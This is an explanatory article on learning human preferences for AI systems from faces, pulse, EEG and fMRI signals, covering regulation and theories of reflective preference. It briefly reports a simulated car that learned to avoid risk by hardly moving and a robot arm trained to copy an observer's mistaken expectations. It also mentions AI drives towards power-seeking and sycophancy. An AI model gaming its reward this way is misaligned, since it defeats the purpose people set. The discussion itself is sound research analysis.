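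There is also evidence that faces contain much information. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between emotional experiences. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, wrote that the scientific conclusions are still debated, and argued that researchers should study movement and the whole body as well as the face.

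These findings conflict less than they seem to. A pattern can be real across tens of thousands of videos and still be weak evidence of what one person's smile meant on one occasion. As with any reverse inference, the strength of that evidence depends on how often people make the same expression without approving, which varies with the setting.

Cui and colleagues predict money instead of emotion, so they don't have to assume that a smile means happiness, but reactions still vary between people and settings. Their network learned from 17 people with an average age of 20, who sat in a quiet room with nothing to do but watch. Ines has boxes to pack, and she may be smiling at something a colleague said. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would have to work out whether a reaction had anything to do with it, and that the network may work less well for groups missing from its training data.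 They suggest that training on a particular user would help. They also warn that people who know about the system may change their expressions to steer it. If Ines learns that frowning makes the arm slow down, she may frown on purpose to slow it.

### Rewards from a driver's pulse

A pulse is harder to fake than a facial expression, and McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used it to train a simulated car to drive through a maze. An optical sensor on the driver's finger measured changes in blood volume. When people are startled or anxious, blood moves from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse wave in the finger shrinks.

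Four people each drove the car for about 20 minutes. A neural network learned to predict the size of the driver's pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen. After that, nobody had to wear the sensor. While the car practised driving by itself, the network looked at each new view and predicted how a driver's pulse would respond. The car's reward was

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

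Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the task counts. The task was to drive fast, get far from the start or reach a goal, and a crash ended the attempt with a penalty of 10. Suppose taking a tight corner at speed has a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse size of 0.2, while slowing down has a task reward of 0.4 and a predicted pulse size of 0.9. If λ is 1, only the task counts, so speeding scores 0.8 and slowing down scores 0.4. If λ is 0.25, slowing down is better, with a score of 0.775 compared with 0.35 for speeding.

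In all three tasks, the car learned faster with a suitable mixture of the task reward and the predicted pulse than with the task reward alone, and it began avoiding collisions sooner. The predicted pulse helps because it falls as the car approaches a wall, whereas the penalty comes only after a crash. To check whether the network was just measuring the distance to the wall, McDuff and Kapoor used that distance as the reward instead. The car did worse, perhaps because distance doesn't reflect things like turning too fast.

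It is less clear how well the network predicted a driver's pulse. In their main tests, McDuff and Kapoor used a network trained on one driver. Its typical error on new views was 0.189, compared with 0.339 for random guesses. If those guesses ranged evenly from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 every time would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. By the same calculation, the networks for two of the other drivers clearly beat a constant guess, and McDuff and Kapoor report that the other drivers' networks gave similar results. The experiment shows that this kind of reward can help a car learn, but the pulse data may have contributed less than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

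### Arousal without valence

McDuff and Kapoor describe the predicted pulse as an indicator of situations that go with high arousal. Arousal, the strength of a reaction, can vary separately from valence, its pleasantness:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | Your team scores in the last minute | Your car skids towards a wall |
| Low arousal | You lie in a warm bath | You wait all afternoon with nothing to do |

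If the pulse wave shrinks whenever arousal is high, the formula penalises pleasant excitement as well as fear, and rewards boredom as well as relaxation. It assumes that arousal is bad, which the pulse data can't establish. This is reasonable in a maze full of walls, because most of what excites the driver is dangerous, but it would be a poor assumption for a machine that chooses films or plans holidays.

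The method could go wrong even in the maze. When λ was low, the car learned to stay safe by hardly moving, because staying still was the surest way to keep a driver calm.

Knowing the valence would help, but it would not show whether a person approves. Ines may find it unpleasant when the arm works quickly close to her and still want it to, because she can then go home on time. A machine rewarded for keeping her comfortable would slow down. To learn that she would rather put up with the discomfort, it would have to offer her the choice or ask her.

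### Rewards from error-related potentials

An error-related potential seems closer to a judgement than a pulse does. It is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs when a person perceives an error, and it can follow a machine's mistake as well as the person's own. Researchers record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp.

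Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used data from an earlier experiment in which 32 electrodes recorded the brain activity of twelve people as they watched a robot do things they did not expect. Kim and colleagues kept only activity between 1 and 20 cycles a second and cut the recordings into two-second pieces, each timed to one of the robot's actions. A small neural network called EEGNet then estimated p, the probability that a piece contained an error-related potential. For each person, they used a network trained on data from the other eleven, so it needed no training data from the person whose signals it decoded.

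The reward at each step was 1 − p, so a movement that the decoder was 90% sure the observer had seen as an error earned 0.1, and one with a 20% chance earned 0.8. Kim and colleagues combined this with rewards for success and penalties for collisions, and used the result to train a simulated robot arm to move a can to a target without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a loaf of bread. They compared it with an arm trained on success and collisions alone, and with one that also received a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. These are the results from late in training:

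| Reward | Successful attempts | Average deviation from the ideal path |
|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 0.52 |
| With the decoded brain signal | 39% | 0.45 |
| With the hand-designed reward | 54% | 0.43 |

Kim and colleagues call the last two comparable. Their success rates are 15 percentage points apart, but they also varied widely from run to run. For all twelve people in the data, the arm trained with the brain signal did better than the one trained on success and collisions alone. For some of them, it also did better than the arm with the hand-designed reward.

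Most of the decoders were right 70–90% of the time. A few were only slightly better than chance, but the arm still improved with them. This is possible in principle because training repeats similar movements many times. Suppose a decoder reports an error after 60% of the movements that an observer sees as wrong and after 40% of the others. If the arm tries a bad movement and a good one 100 times each, the decoder will report about 60 errors for the bad one and 40 for the good one, and chance will reverse the order less than 1% of the time. But if the decoder reports every sudden movement as an error, the arm will learn to avoid sudden movements.

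Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings and a similar task, with longer training. They changed the brain-signal reward to 0.5 − p, which is zero when the decoder is undecided, and multiplied it by a weight before adding it to the reward based on success and collisions.

| Weight on the brain signal | Successful attempts | Average collisions |
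|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

With the brain signal weighted at 0.3, the arm learned faster than without it for nearly all of the twelve people. At 0.5, the arm collided least but also succeeded least, much like the car that stayed safe by hardly moving. In the earlier study, the best weight was 0.7, the highest tested. The two studies use different reward formulas, so their weights aren't directly comparable, and neither study gives an engineer the right weight for a new task.

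A more serious weakness of both studies is that none of the twelve people ever saw the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues replayed old recordings of people watching a different robot, and neither paper explains how they matched the recordings to the arm's movements. If they played an "error" recording whenever the arm did something bad, the judgement came from their own rule for what was bad, and the brain data only added noise. If they played the recordings in an order unrelated to what the arm was doing, the arm could not have learned from them which movements were better, and the improvement must have some other cause.

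They could have checked this by shuffling the recordings and training the arm again. If the arm had learned just as well, something other than the brain signal would have been teaching it. Without that comparison, the success with weak decoders is hard to interpret, because we would expect the same result if the signal's content didn't matter. The studies support only the conclusion that a robot may be able to learn from feedback as noisy as a decoded brain signal. To show that a robot can learn from a person's brain, researchers would need people to watch the arm while it trains.

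### When the observer's expectation is wrong

The people in the original recordings were reacting to robot actions that violated their expectations. An error-related potential therefore depends on what the observer thought the robot should do, which may differ from what it ought to have done. Suppose the decoder gives p = 0.8 whenever Ines sees an action as an error and p = 0.2 otherwise. With the formula 0.5 − p, the rewards are:

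| | Ines thinks it is right | Ines thinks it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| The action serves her goals | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The action works against her goals | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The two rows are identical, so the reward tells us nothing about Ines's goals beyond what her beliefs about the action already reflect. If the arm swings wide to avoid a cup of hot coffee that she has forgotten about, she may see a clumsy detour, and the arm will learn to take the direct route. If she wrongly believes that milk cartons belong with the cans, the arm can put every carton in the wrong bin without producing a signal. A better decoder would only teach the arm her mistaken beliefs more efficiently. This is the same problem as with Sam and the wasabi, except that Ines has not made a choice.

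Expectations also change. If the arm makes the same mistake every day, Ines may come to expect it, and the signal may fade although she still wants the arm to stop. The signal may also appear when an improved arm does something sensible that she has never seen before. The bus experiment relied on surprise too. Cui and colleagues had the bus change its plan at random now and then because they thought violating people's expectations would produce stronger reactions. They list changing expectations among the things their model leaves out.

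Kim and colleagues had in mind people's preference for a robot that keeps its distance from obstacles. But they measured success against a path they had defined themselves, and did not ask the twelve observers which path they preferred. So even the result in the first table shows only that the arm came closer to the researchers' idea of a good path, not whether the observers shared that idea.

Since the signal depends on both a person's goals and her beliefs, it may work better as a cue to ask a question than as a reward. When the decoder detects a likely error, the arm could pause and explain that it is avoiding the coffee. Ines could then correct the robot or realise that she was mistaken. Answering would take some of the effort that implicit feedback was supposed to save, but she would get far fewer questions than if the arm asked about every movement.

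### A language model tuned on readers' brain activity

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, applied a similar idea to text. They used existing eye-tracking and EEG recordings of twelve people reading roughly 400 sentences from film reviews. For each word, the data include 840 numbers that describe the reader's brain activity while they looked at it.

Harada and Oseki paired each positive sentence with neutral or negative ones and labelled the positive one as preferred. They then trained a decoder based on the language model Llama 3 to score the preferred sentence higher, using the standard choice formula with b set to 1.

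| Information given to the decoder | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% |
| Text and brain activity | 82.9% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% |

Most of the accuracy came from the text. With brain activity added, the decoder got about 36 more pairs right in every 1,000. Using random numbers in place of the brain data made the decoder worse, which suggests that the brain data contained something relevant. Real recordings from the wrong sentences would have been a stricter comparison, since they differ from the correct recordings only in their connection with the text.

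Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's rankings to train GPT-2, a much older and smaller language model than those in current chatbots, by direct preference optimisation. It learned to write more positive film reviews. When another language model judged which reviews were more positive, this version did about as well as one trained on people's explicit ratings, or slightly better. But so did the version trained on rankings from the text alone, so the experiment gives little reason to think the brain data improved the final model.

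A bigger problem is that the "preferred" labels mark whether a sentence praises a film, not whether the reader liked the sentence. The twelve readers had to judge whether each sentence was positive, so their brain activity may reflect that judgement. A reader could enjoy a witty attack on a bad film more than a line of bland praise, and the decoder would still learn to rank the praise higher. One published example begins with the opening of a scathing review, a question about whether anyone really needs a 77-minute film to explain the obvious. The trained model continues it with an enthusiastic yes. The model has learned to write positive text, as Harada and Oseki intended, but we can't tell whether any of the twelve readers would have wanted that.

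A test of preference would ask people to read two replies to their own question and choose the one they would rather have received. Researchers would then check how well brain activity alone predicts the choice. Harada and Oseki say that nobody has yet collected an EEG dataset for training language models on preferences. Other researchers have looked for brain signals that track how much a person values something, which is closer to what such a test would need.

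### The European ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

If Ines works in the European Union, the law may prohibit her employer from using a robot that learns from her face. The EU's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

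The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, express serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems. They note that expressions of emotion vary considerably between cultures and situations, and even within one person. They also list limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings, nearly the same terms that Barrett and colleagues had used in their review. A second reason, which doesn't depend on the science, is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor and could use the results against them.

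The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and tiredness as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects a drowsy driver. The ban also doesn't cover detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (2025), the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property. A robot arm that stops when Ines looks frightened might therefore qualify for the exception, but one that uses her facial expressions to learn how she likes her boxes packed probably would not.

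A decoder like that of Cui and colleagues seems to infer an emotion, though the manufacturer could object that it only predicts a reward. The recitals name satisfaction as an example of an emotion, and it is hard to see how a machine could estimate from Ines's face whether she approves of its work without estimating whether she is satisfied. Error-related potentials are a less clear case, because noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion.

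Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The same robot could therefore learn from Ines's face in her own kitchen, where she is free to switch it off, but her smiles would be no easier to interpret.

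## Measuring value in the brain

An error-related potential can show that a machine did something a person didn't expect, which is only loosely related to what the person wants. Other researchers look for brain activity that rises with how much someone values the thing in front of them. In several experiments, such activity predicted what buyers in a market would pay for, even though the same people's ratings and choices did not.

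### Predicting purchases in a scanner

Suppose Hana is lying in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. A screen shows her a desk lamp and then its price, and she decides whether to buy it. In 2007 Brian Knutson and colleagues used a task like this to study brain activity before a purchase.

*Neural mechanisms of credit card spending* describes two of the signals they found. Activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to process rewards, predicted purchases while people were looking at the product and its price, but not at the moment of decision. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, predicted purchases once the price appeared. It also rose with the gap between what people said they would pay and the actual price. If Hana would pay $30 for the lamp and it costs $20,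 the gap is $10. *Purchase decision-making is modulated by vestibular stimulation* describes the third signal, activity in the right insula, which predicted that people would not buy.

The order of these signals fits the idea that people react to the lamp first and then weigh it against the price. But researchers could link the prefrontal activity to net value only because people had told them what they would pay. Since the signal was identified by its correlation with what people said, we need other evidence before using it to correct what they say.

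### Forecasting a market from a few brains

Gregory Berns and Sara Moore looked for such evidence in music sales. In 2006 they scanned adolescents' brains as they listened to and rated clips of little-known songs. Scientific American's *Brain Scans Predict Pop Hits* reports 32 participants, while Discover's *What Makes a Song Commercially Successful?* reports 27. The ratings correlated with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. According to *Can Brain Scans Predict Music Sales?* (2011), Berns and Moore then averaged each song's brain activity across listeners and compared it with sales up to May 2010. Accumbens activity was the best predictor, accounting for about 10% of the variation in sales (a correlation of roughly 0.3). The adolescents' own ratings did not correlate with sales.

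The sales figures included albums and compilations, so a song's figure could be high because of the other songs sold with it. Berns also said, in a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Neurotriumph* (2011), that brain responses could predict about a third of the songs that later sold more than 20,000 units. But he found that threshold by plotting the data, and the one-third figure doesn't show how often the same responses occurred for songs that flopped.

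*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) reports a more direct comparison. The researchers scanned the brains of 30 people as they decided whether to put money towards 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Each person had $5, and the researchers carried out one of their decisions with real money. Afterwards, people rated how much they liked each project, how likely it was to succeed and how it made them feel. Eighteen of the projects later reached their funding targets on Kickstarter.

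| Information used | Correct predictions of each person's choices | Correct forecasts of internet funding |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (and, for the forecasts, choices) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 56.5% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Asking Hana predicts what she will fund far better than scanning her brain does, and adding the scan to her answers doesn't improve the prediction. The 86.4% figure may be somewhat too high, because people gave their ratings after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices. However, the ratings and choices predicted the market no better than chance, while accumbens activity contained some information about it.

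Genevsky and colleagues got similar results with 32 more people and another 36 projects. Forecasts based on the brain regions were right for 61.1% of outcomes, and those based on behaviour for 55.8%. However, only 14 of those projects succeeded, so predicting failure every time would also have been right 61.1% of the time (22 of 36). The researchers tested their accuracy against 50%, which is the right benchmark only if successes and failures are equally common in the test.

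They were equally common in the main study, but the type of picture was another simple cue. Projects whose picture showed a face reached their targets 83% of the time, compared with 50% for pictures of text and 17% for pictures of places. With 12 projects of each kind, a rule that predicts success for faces and failure for places, and guesses at random for text, would be right 72% of the time. This rule was chosen with the results already known, and accumbens activity remained associated with success after the researchers allowed for the type of picture. Still, a company would want to know that a scanner can predict success better than free cues can.

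### Why a market may follow the accumbens

It seems odd that a person's brain could forecast other people's choices better than the person's own choice does. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain it by splitting the value of an option into two parts:

value to Hana = value shared by most people + value particular to Hana

In their account, accumbens activity reflects an early emotional reaction that most people share. Hana's choice also depends on her memories, circumstances and budget, which are a poor guide to other people's choices.

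Random differences between people can't be the whole explanation, because averaging removes most of them. Suppose the shared value of different projects has a variance of 1 (a measure of spread), and each person's particular tastes add a variance of 9. Averaging 30 people cuts the 9 to 0.3, so their average choice would still correlate with the shared value at about 0.88 (the square root of 1/1.3). Choices would fail as a forecast only if the people in the scanner had tastes in common that the wider public lacks. If these tastes add a variance of 4, the correlation drops to 0.43 (the square root of 1/5.3). A brain signal that doesn't reflect those tastes but has a noise variance of 2 would do better, at 0.58 (the square root of 1/3).

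Genevsky, Tong and Knutson tested this using brain data from earlier experiments and new online choices from 2,956 people about crowdfunding and 992 about videos. Accumbens activity forecast both kinds of online choice. For crowdfunding, the laboratory group's choices forecast those of the quarter of online participants who most resembled the group in age, sex and similar characteristics, but not those of the quarter who resembled it least, as the explanation predicts. For videos, the laboratory choices didn't forecast online choices even in the best-matched quarter, a result the explanation predicts less clearly.

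The new online choices had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.24 with the real outcomes in the original experiments, neither statistically significant, so they are a doubtful stand-in for a market. Because the study reused old brain recordings, it isn't an independent replication of the scans.

Other laboratories have found similar signals. Salimpoor, van den Bosch and colleagues (2013) report in *Interactions Between the Nucleus Accumbens and Auditory Cortices Predict Music Reward Value* that activity in the nucleus accumbens best predicted how much listeners valued music they were hearing for the first time. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* lists fMRI studies that forecast the success of advertisements, small loans, online videos and shared news articles. But a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed and went unpublished.

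A few studies also compare brain activity with what people say about their own future behaviour. *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* summarises one in which prefrontal activity predicted changes in people's sunscreen use a week later 23% more accurately than their stated attitudes and intentions did. But someone who says she means to use sunscreen and then forgets may have described her preference correctly, and the scan may have picked up how likely she was to act on it.

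### Decoding one person's preferences

Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2022) claim in *Contradicted by the Brain* that brain activity can contradict a person's stated preferences. They used EEG to record the brain activity of 31 volunteers while showing them 240 computer-generated faces, two per second. The volunteers silently counted the faces they found attractive. After each batch of 60, they saw the faces again and clicked on those they had counted. Each face came up for selection three times, so the number of clicks gave it a score from 0 to 3.

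For each person, the researchers trained a simple decoder to estimate this score from brain activity in the 0.8 seconds or so after a face appeared. The decoder beat chance for 28 of the 31 people. The researchers measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the decoder scores a randomly chosen preferred face above a randomly chosen other face. Guessing at random would give 0.5. The paper reports an average of 0.70 in the text and 0.66 in a caption.

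Even this result may overstate the decoder's performance. Each face appeared up to six times, and the researchers tested the decoder by leaving out one response at a time, so the training data could include other responses to the same face. The decoder may therefore have partly learned to recognise individual faces. Leaving out all responses to a face at once would have been a stricter test.

The claim about contradiction comes from a second analysis, limited to faces that a person had never selected. Among these, Davis and colleagues compared the faces that the group liked most with those it liked least. A decoder told the two kinds apart better than chance for 13 of the 25 people whose data allowed the test, with an average AUC of 0.66. The researchers conclude that these people's brains showed a preference they had denied.

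Other explanations don't require a hidden preference. Volunteers could only select a face or leave it, so Hana might leave out a face she finds fairly attractive, and her brain might respond to it more than to one she finds plain. Her answers and her brain activity would then agree. She might also notice that other people would admire a face, or look harder at younger faces. Any of these would produce a difference between popular and unpopular faces.

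#### When the decoder and the person disagree

The first analysis treated people's own choices as correct, so every disagreement counted as the decoder's mistake. But people may sometimes be wrong about what they prefer. Suppose Hana says yes or no to 100 faces, her answers match her real preferences for 90 of them, and a decoder agrees with her on 70. The decoder is right about 80 faces if all 10 of her mistakes are among the 30 disagreements, but only 60 if they are all among the agreements. We can't determine from the recordings where between 60 and 80 the true figure lies.

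But even in the case most favourable to the decoder, Hana is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The decoder would deserve more trust than Hana when they differ only if she were wrong in more than half of those cases, and we would need a reason independent of the decoder to think she is wrong that often.

In a fair test, researchers would record the decoder's predictions before giving Hana another chance to answer. Suppose she rejected 100 faces, and the decoder classes 50 of them as preferred. If she accepts 20 of those 50 when she has more time, and only 5 of the others, the brain signal contained information that her hurried answers missed. Researchers could also offer her choices with consequences, or ask her later which choice she was happier with. In each case, though, the reason to trust the brain signal would be that it agreed with something else she says or does. If she looked again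 carefully and still rejected the faces, a persistent brain response would be poor grounds for telling her that she likes them.

### Wanting and liking

Even a perfect measure of the accumbens signal might not measure enjoyment. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Wanting in this sense needn't involve a plan or a belief that the thing is good. They argue that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, and that dopamine, a chemical messenger the accumbens relies on heavily, mainly drives wanting.

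Much of the evidence comes from rats and mice. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as human babies do, and researchers take these movements as signs of liking and disliking. After Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder to reach something sweet but didn't show more signs of liking it.

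Berridge and Robinson use the distinction to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive to the drug and reminders of it, so the craving grows even if the pleasure fades. Some medical cases are consistent with this. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively after taking drugs that imitate dopamine, and many of them stop when doctors reduce the dose.

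Wanting and liking may be less separate in people than in rats, and reading pleasure from a rat's face is itself a reverse inference. In a 2019 music experiment by Laura Ferreri and colleagues, a drug that raises dopamine increased listeners' pleasure, while one that blocks it reduced their pleasure. *Neuromarketing and consumer neuroscience* cites studies in which stimulating dopamine systems produced feelings of well-being, though Berridge argues that some early patients who kept stimulating their own brains may have wanted the stimulation without enjoying it. The accumbens also contains small areas that affect liking, and fMRI measures blood oxygen there, not dopamine, so activity in the accumbens could accompany wanting, liking or both.

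Neither of them is the same as approving. Suppose Hana is trying to give up smoking:

| | Pull beforehand | Enjoyment | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cigarette | Strong | Weak | No |
| A second helping of cake | Strong | Strong | No |
| A swim in cold water | Weak | Strong | Yes |

A machine that gave a person whatever she felt most drawn to might bring her cigarettes and cake and never suggest a swim. A brain signal that tracks this pull could still be excellent for forecasting sales, because people often buy what they feel drawn to. If a signal predicts purchases, that is therefore only weak evidence that it shows what people enjoy, and weaker evidence that it shows what they would endorse.

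### Inferring the brain's reward functions

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proposal to identify the human brain's reward functions and build suitable ones into AI systems, leaving out drives towards aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. One hoped-for benefit is that such systems would gain less and less from pushing any one goal to an extreme, much as water stops being rewarding once a person has drunk enough.

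Mineault and colleagues describe why the brain's objectives are hard to infer. People have many drives, including those for food, sleep, affection and social recognition, and these drives change over a lifetime. Researchers often train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network most resembles the brain, in the hope that the brain has a similar objective. But a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people who spoke only English. Mineault and colleagues conclude that "a lack of identifiability" currently prevents this method from revealing the brain's objectives, and they suggest more discriminating tests and a wider range of networks.

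#### Working back from dopamine

Another route starts from the finding that many dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, the difference between how well things go and how well the animal expected them to go. Leaving out the discount for delay, the standard formula is:

prediction error = reward now + reward expected afterwards − reward expected beforehand

If researchers could measure the error and both expectations, they could solve for the reward. The error alone isn't enough. Suppose Hana's doorbell rings, her dopamine neurons signal an error of 2, and a friend then comes in without causing any further signal. At least two accounts fit:

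| Account and event | Reward now | Expected beforehand | Expected afterwards | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys the bell: it rings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| She enjoys the bell: friend comes in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She enjoys the visit: bell rings | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| She enjoys the visit: friend comes in | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that accepted the first account, that she enjoys only the bell, would keep ringing it. Researchers could test the two accounts by ringing the bell when nobody is there. The empty doorstep should produce an error of −2 if she enjoys the visit and no error if she enjoys only the bell. The first account could also explain an error of −2 if it included a penalty of 2 for an empty doorstep. But then a bell without a visitor would be worth nothing to her overall, so the machine would have no reason to ring it.

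Brain data can therefore settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. For example, behaviour alone can't rule out the possibility, raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, that Hana's choices come from a planner that ignores all rewards. That explanation would be hard to maintain if changing a reward signal in her brain changed what she did.

#### Which process counts as her values

The proposal still needs a normative assumption. Cocaine raises dopamine levels directly, whatever else happens to the user, so if we applied the formula to her brain, we would infer that cocaine is very rewarding. One researcher could accept this as a fact about her reward function. Another could reply that the reading is false because the drug interferes with the system that normally tracks reward. They could agree on all the neural facts and still disagree about whether a machine that served her should give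 her the drug.

Mineault and colleagues describe how a young songbird memorises its tutor's song. While the bird practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when a note matches that song better than expected. This suggests how people might acquire rewards from their culture. But a bird with a bad tutor would presumably get the same signal for copying a bad song well. A person's learned rewards could likewise reflect standards she would reject if she thought about where they came from.

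The screening step also requires someone to judge which drives to keep, because nothing in a recording shows that aggression should be discarded and affection kept. Mineault and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that the right values for an AI system may differ from human ones and that the aim is not to copy human reward functions exactly.

Knowing the mechanism can still narrow disagreements among people who share some assumptions. Suppose Hana's gambling began when she started a Parkinson's drug and ended when she stopped. Most people, probably including Hana, would call it a side effect and not one of her goals, a conclusion they could not have reached from her betting record alone.

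### Brain-response models and consumer headsets in 2026

No device that people can wear at home comes close to measuring dopamine signals in this detail. Recent progress has been mostly in predicting brain activity and in decoding words from it. In 2025, a model called TRIBE, built by researchers at Meta, won a competition for predicting people's fMRI responses to films from the pictures, sound and dialogue. A studio could use such a model to estimate viewers' responses without scanning them. But it would still have to infer from the predicted responses whether viewers wanted more, and the model's errors would add to the errors of that reverse inference.

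Meta's Brain2Qwerty uses brain activity to decode the text a person is typing. Its second version got 61% of words right on average, up from 40%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*. Even when the decoding is correct, it recovers only what the person typed, which may be a good or bad guide to what they want.

Consumer firms are collecting far more data, though it is much coarser. An investigation published in *Science* in November 2026 found that companies selling EEG headsets had gathered tens of millions of hours of recordings. Tom's Hardware reports that several use them to train "brain foundation models", which learn recurring patterns that developers can adapt to particular tasks. Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband, trained one on about 50,000 hours, a small part of the more than one billion minutes (about 17 million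 hours) it claims to have.

Interaxon's privacy policy did not explicitly mention using brain data to train AI until *Science* asked about it. Of the 57 companies *Science* examined, four had no privacy policy and 11 had one that covered only website visitors, according to Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor*. Chile and four US states have passed laws protecting direct recordings of nerve activity, as Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports. Ethicists worry that such laws cover the raw data but not what companies infer from them, which would include preferences.

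More recordings won't necessarily bring these companies closer to measuring value. Most consumer headsets have one to six electrodes, compared with 19 to 25 in a typical clinical system, and the accumbens lies deep in the brain. Researchers who forecast markets mostly use fMRI because it can detect activity in deep regions, although some have used EEG to forecast the popularity of film trailers and online videos.

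The models also need labelled data to learn from. The start-up Piramidal trained a model that detected nine out of ten seizures in a pilot study, and doctors can establish whether a seizure occurred. Neurable sells headphones that estimate how well the wearer is concentrating. Military Times' *AI-powered military neurotech* (2026) explains that the company's algorithm uses people's speed and accuracy on tasks as the true measure of focus. To detect preferences in the same way, a company would need recordings labelled with what people wanted, and the obvious ways to get those labels are to ask people or to watch what they choose.

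## Proposals to infer what people would want on reflection

Brain recordings, choices and survey answers are better evidence of what people want now than of what they would want on reflection. Philosophers have tried to define these reflective preferences more precisely, and some AI researchers hope that machines could infer them.

Jonas smokes ten cigarettes a day, but he wants to quit and hates being told to stop. He would have reason to complain if a machine served his revealed preference by ordering him more cigarettes, or served his stated preference by lecturing him whenever he opened a packet.

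### Desires about desires and better-informed selves

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people, unlike other animals, can want to have different desires from the ones they have. A smoker may have a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire to be free of that craving. Frankfurt described an "unwilling addict", who can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will. A "wanton" may feel the same conflict between desires but doesn't care which of them wins. Both may buy the same cigarettes, so a shop can't use their purchases to tell which is which.

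Wanting to have a desire is also different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. A machine that gave him the drug would have inferred his preferences incorrectly.

It is less clear why the second-order desire should have more authority. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire. Jonas might want to stop wanting cigarettes only because his new friends look down on smokers, and he might reject that wish too if he thought about it.

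The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's "true" preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. If Jonas buys light cigarettes because he believes they are harmless, his true preference may be different. When Harsanyi added up people's preferences to judge what was good for society, he also left out antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism or envy. Leaving them out is a moral judgement, since a sadist may be perfectly well informed.

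Peter Railton's 1986 version is closer to asking for advice. It holds that what is good for Jonas is what a fully informed and rational Jonas would want the actual Jonas to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Jonas's ideal self might have no craving and so no use for nicotine patches. A machine that copied the ideal self's choices would then not buy any patches, whereas one that followed his advice to the actual Jonas might.

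All these definitions leave someone to decide what counts as adequate information. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that this decision requires value judgements from outside the theory of preferences. For example, a film about a man dying of lung cancer might change Jonas's mind when a table of the same risks would not. We could say that the film made him understand the risks, or that it frightened him into giving them too much weight.

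### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version of this idea for machines. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

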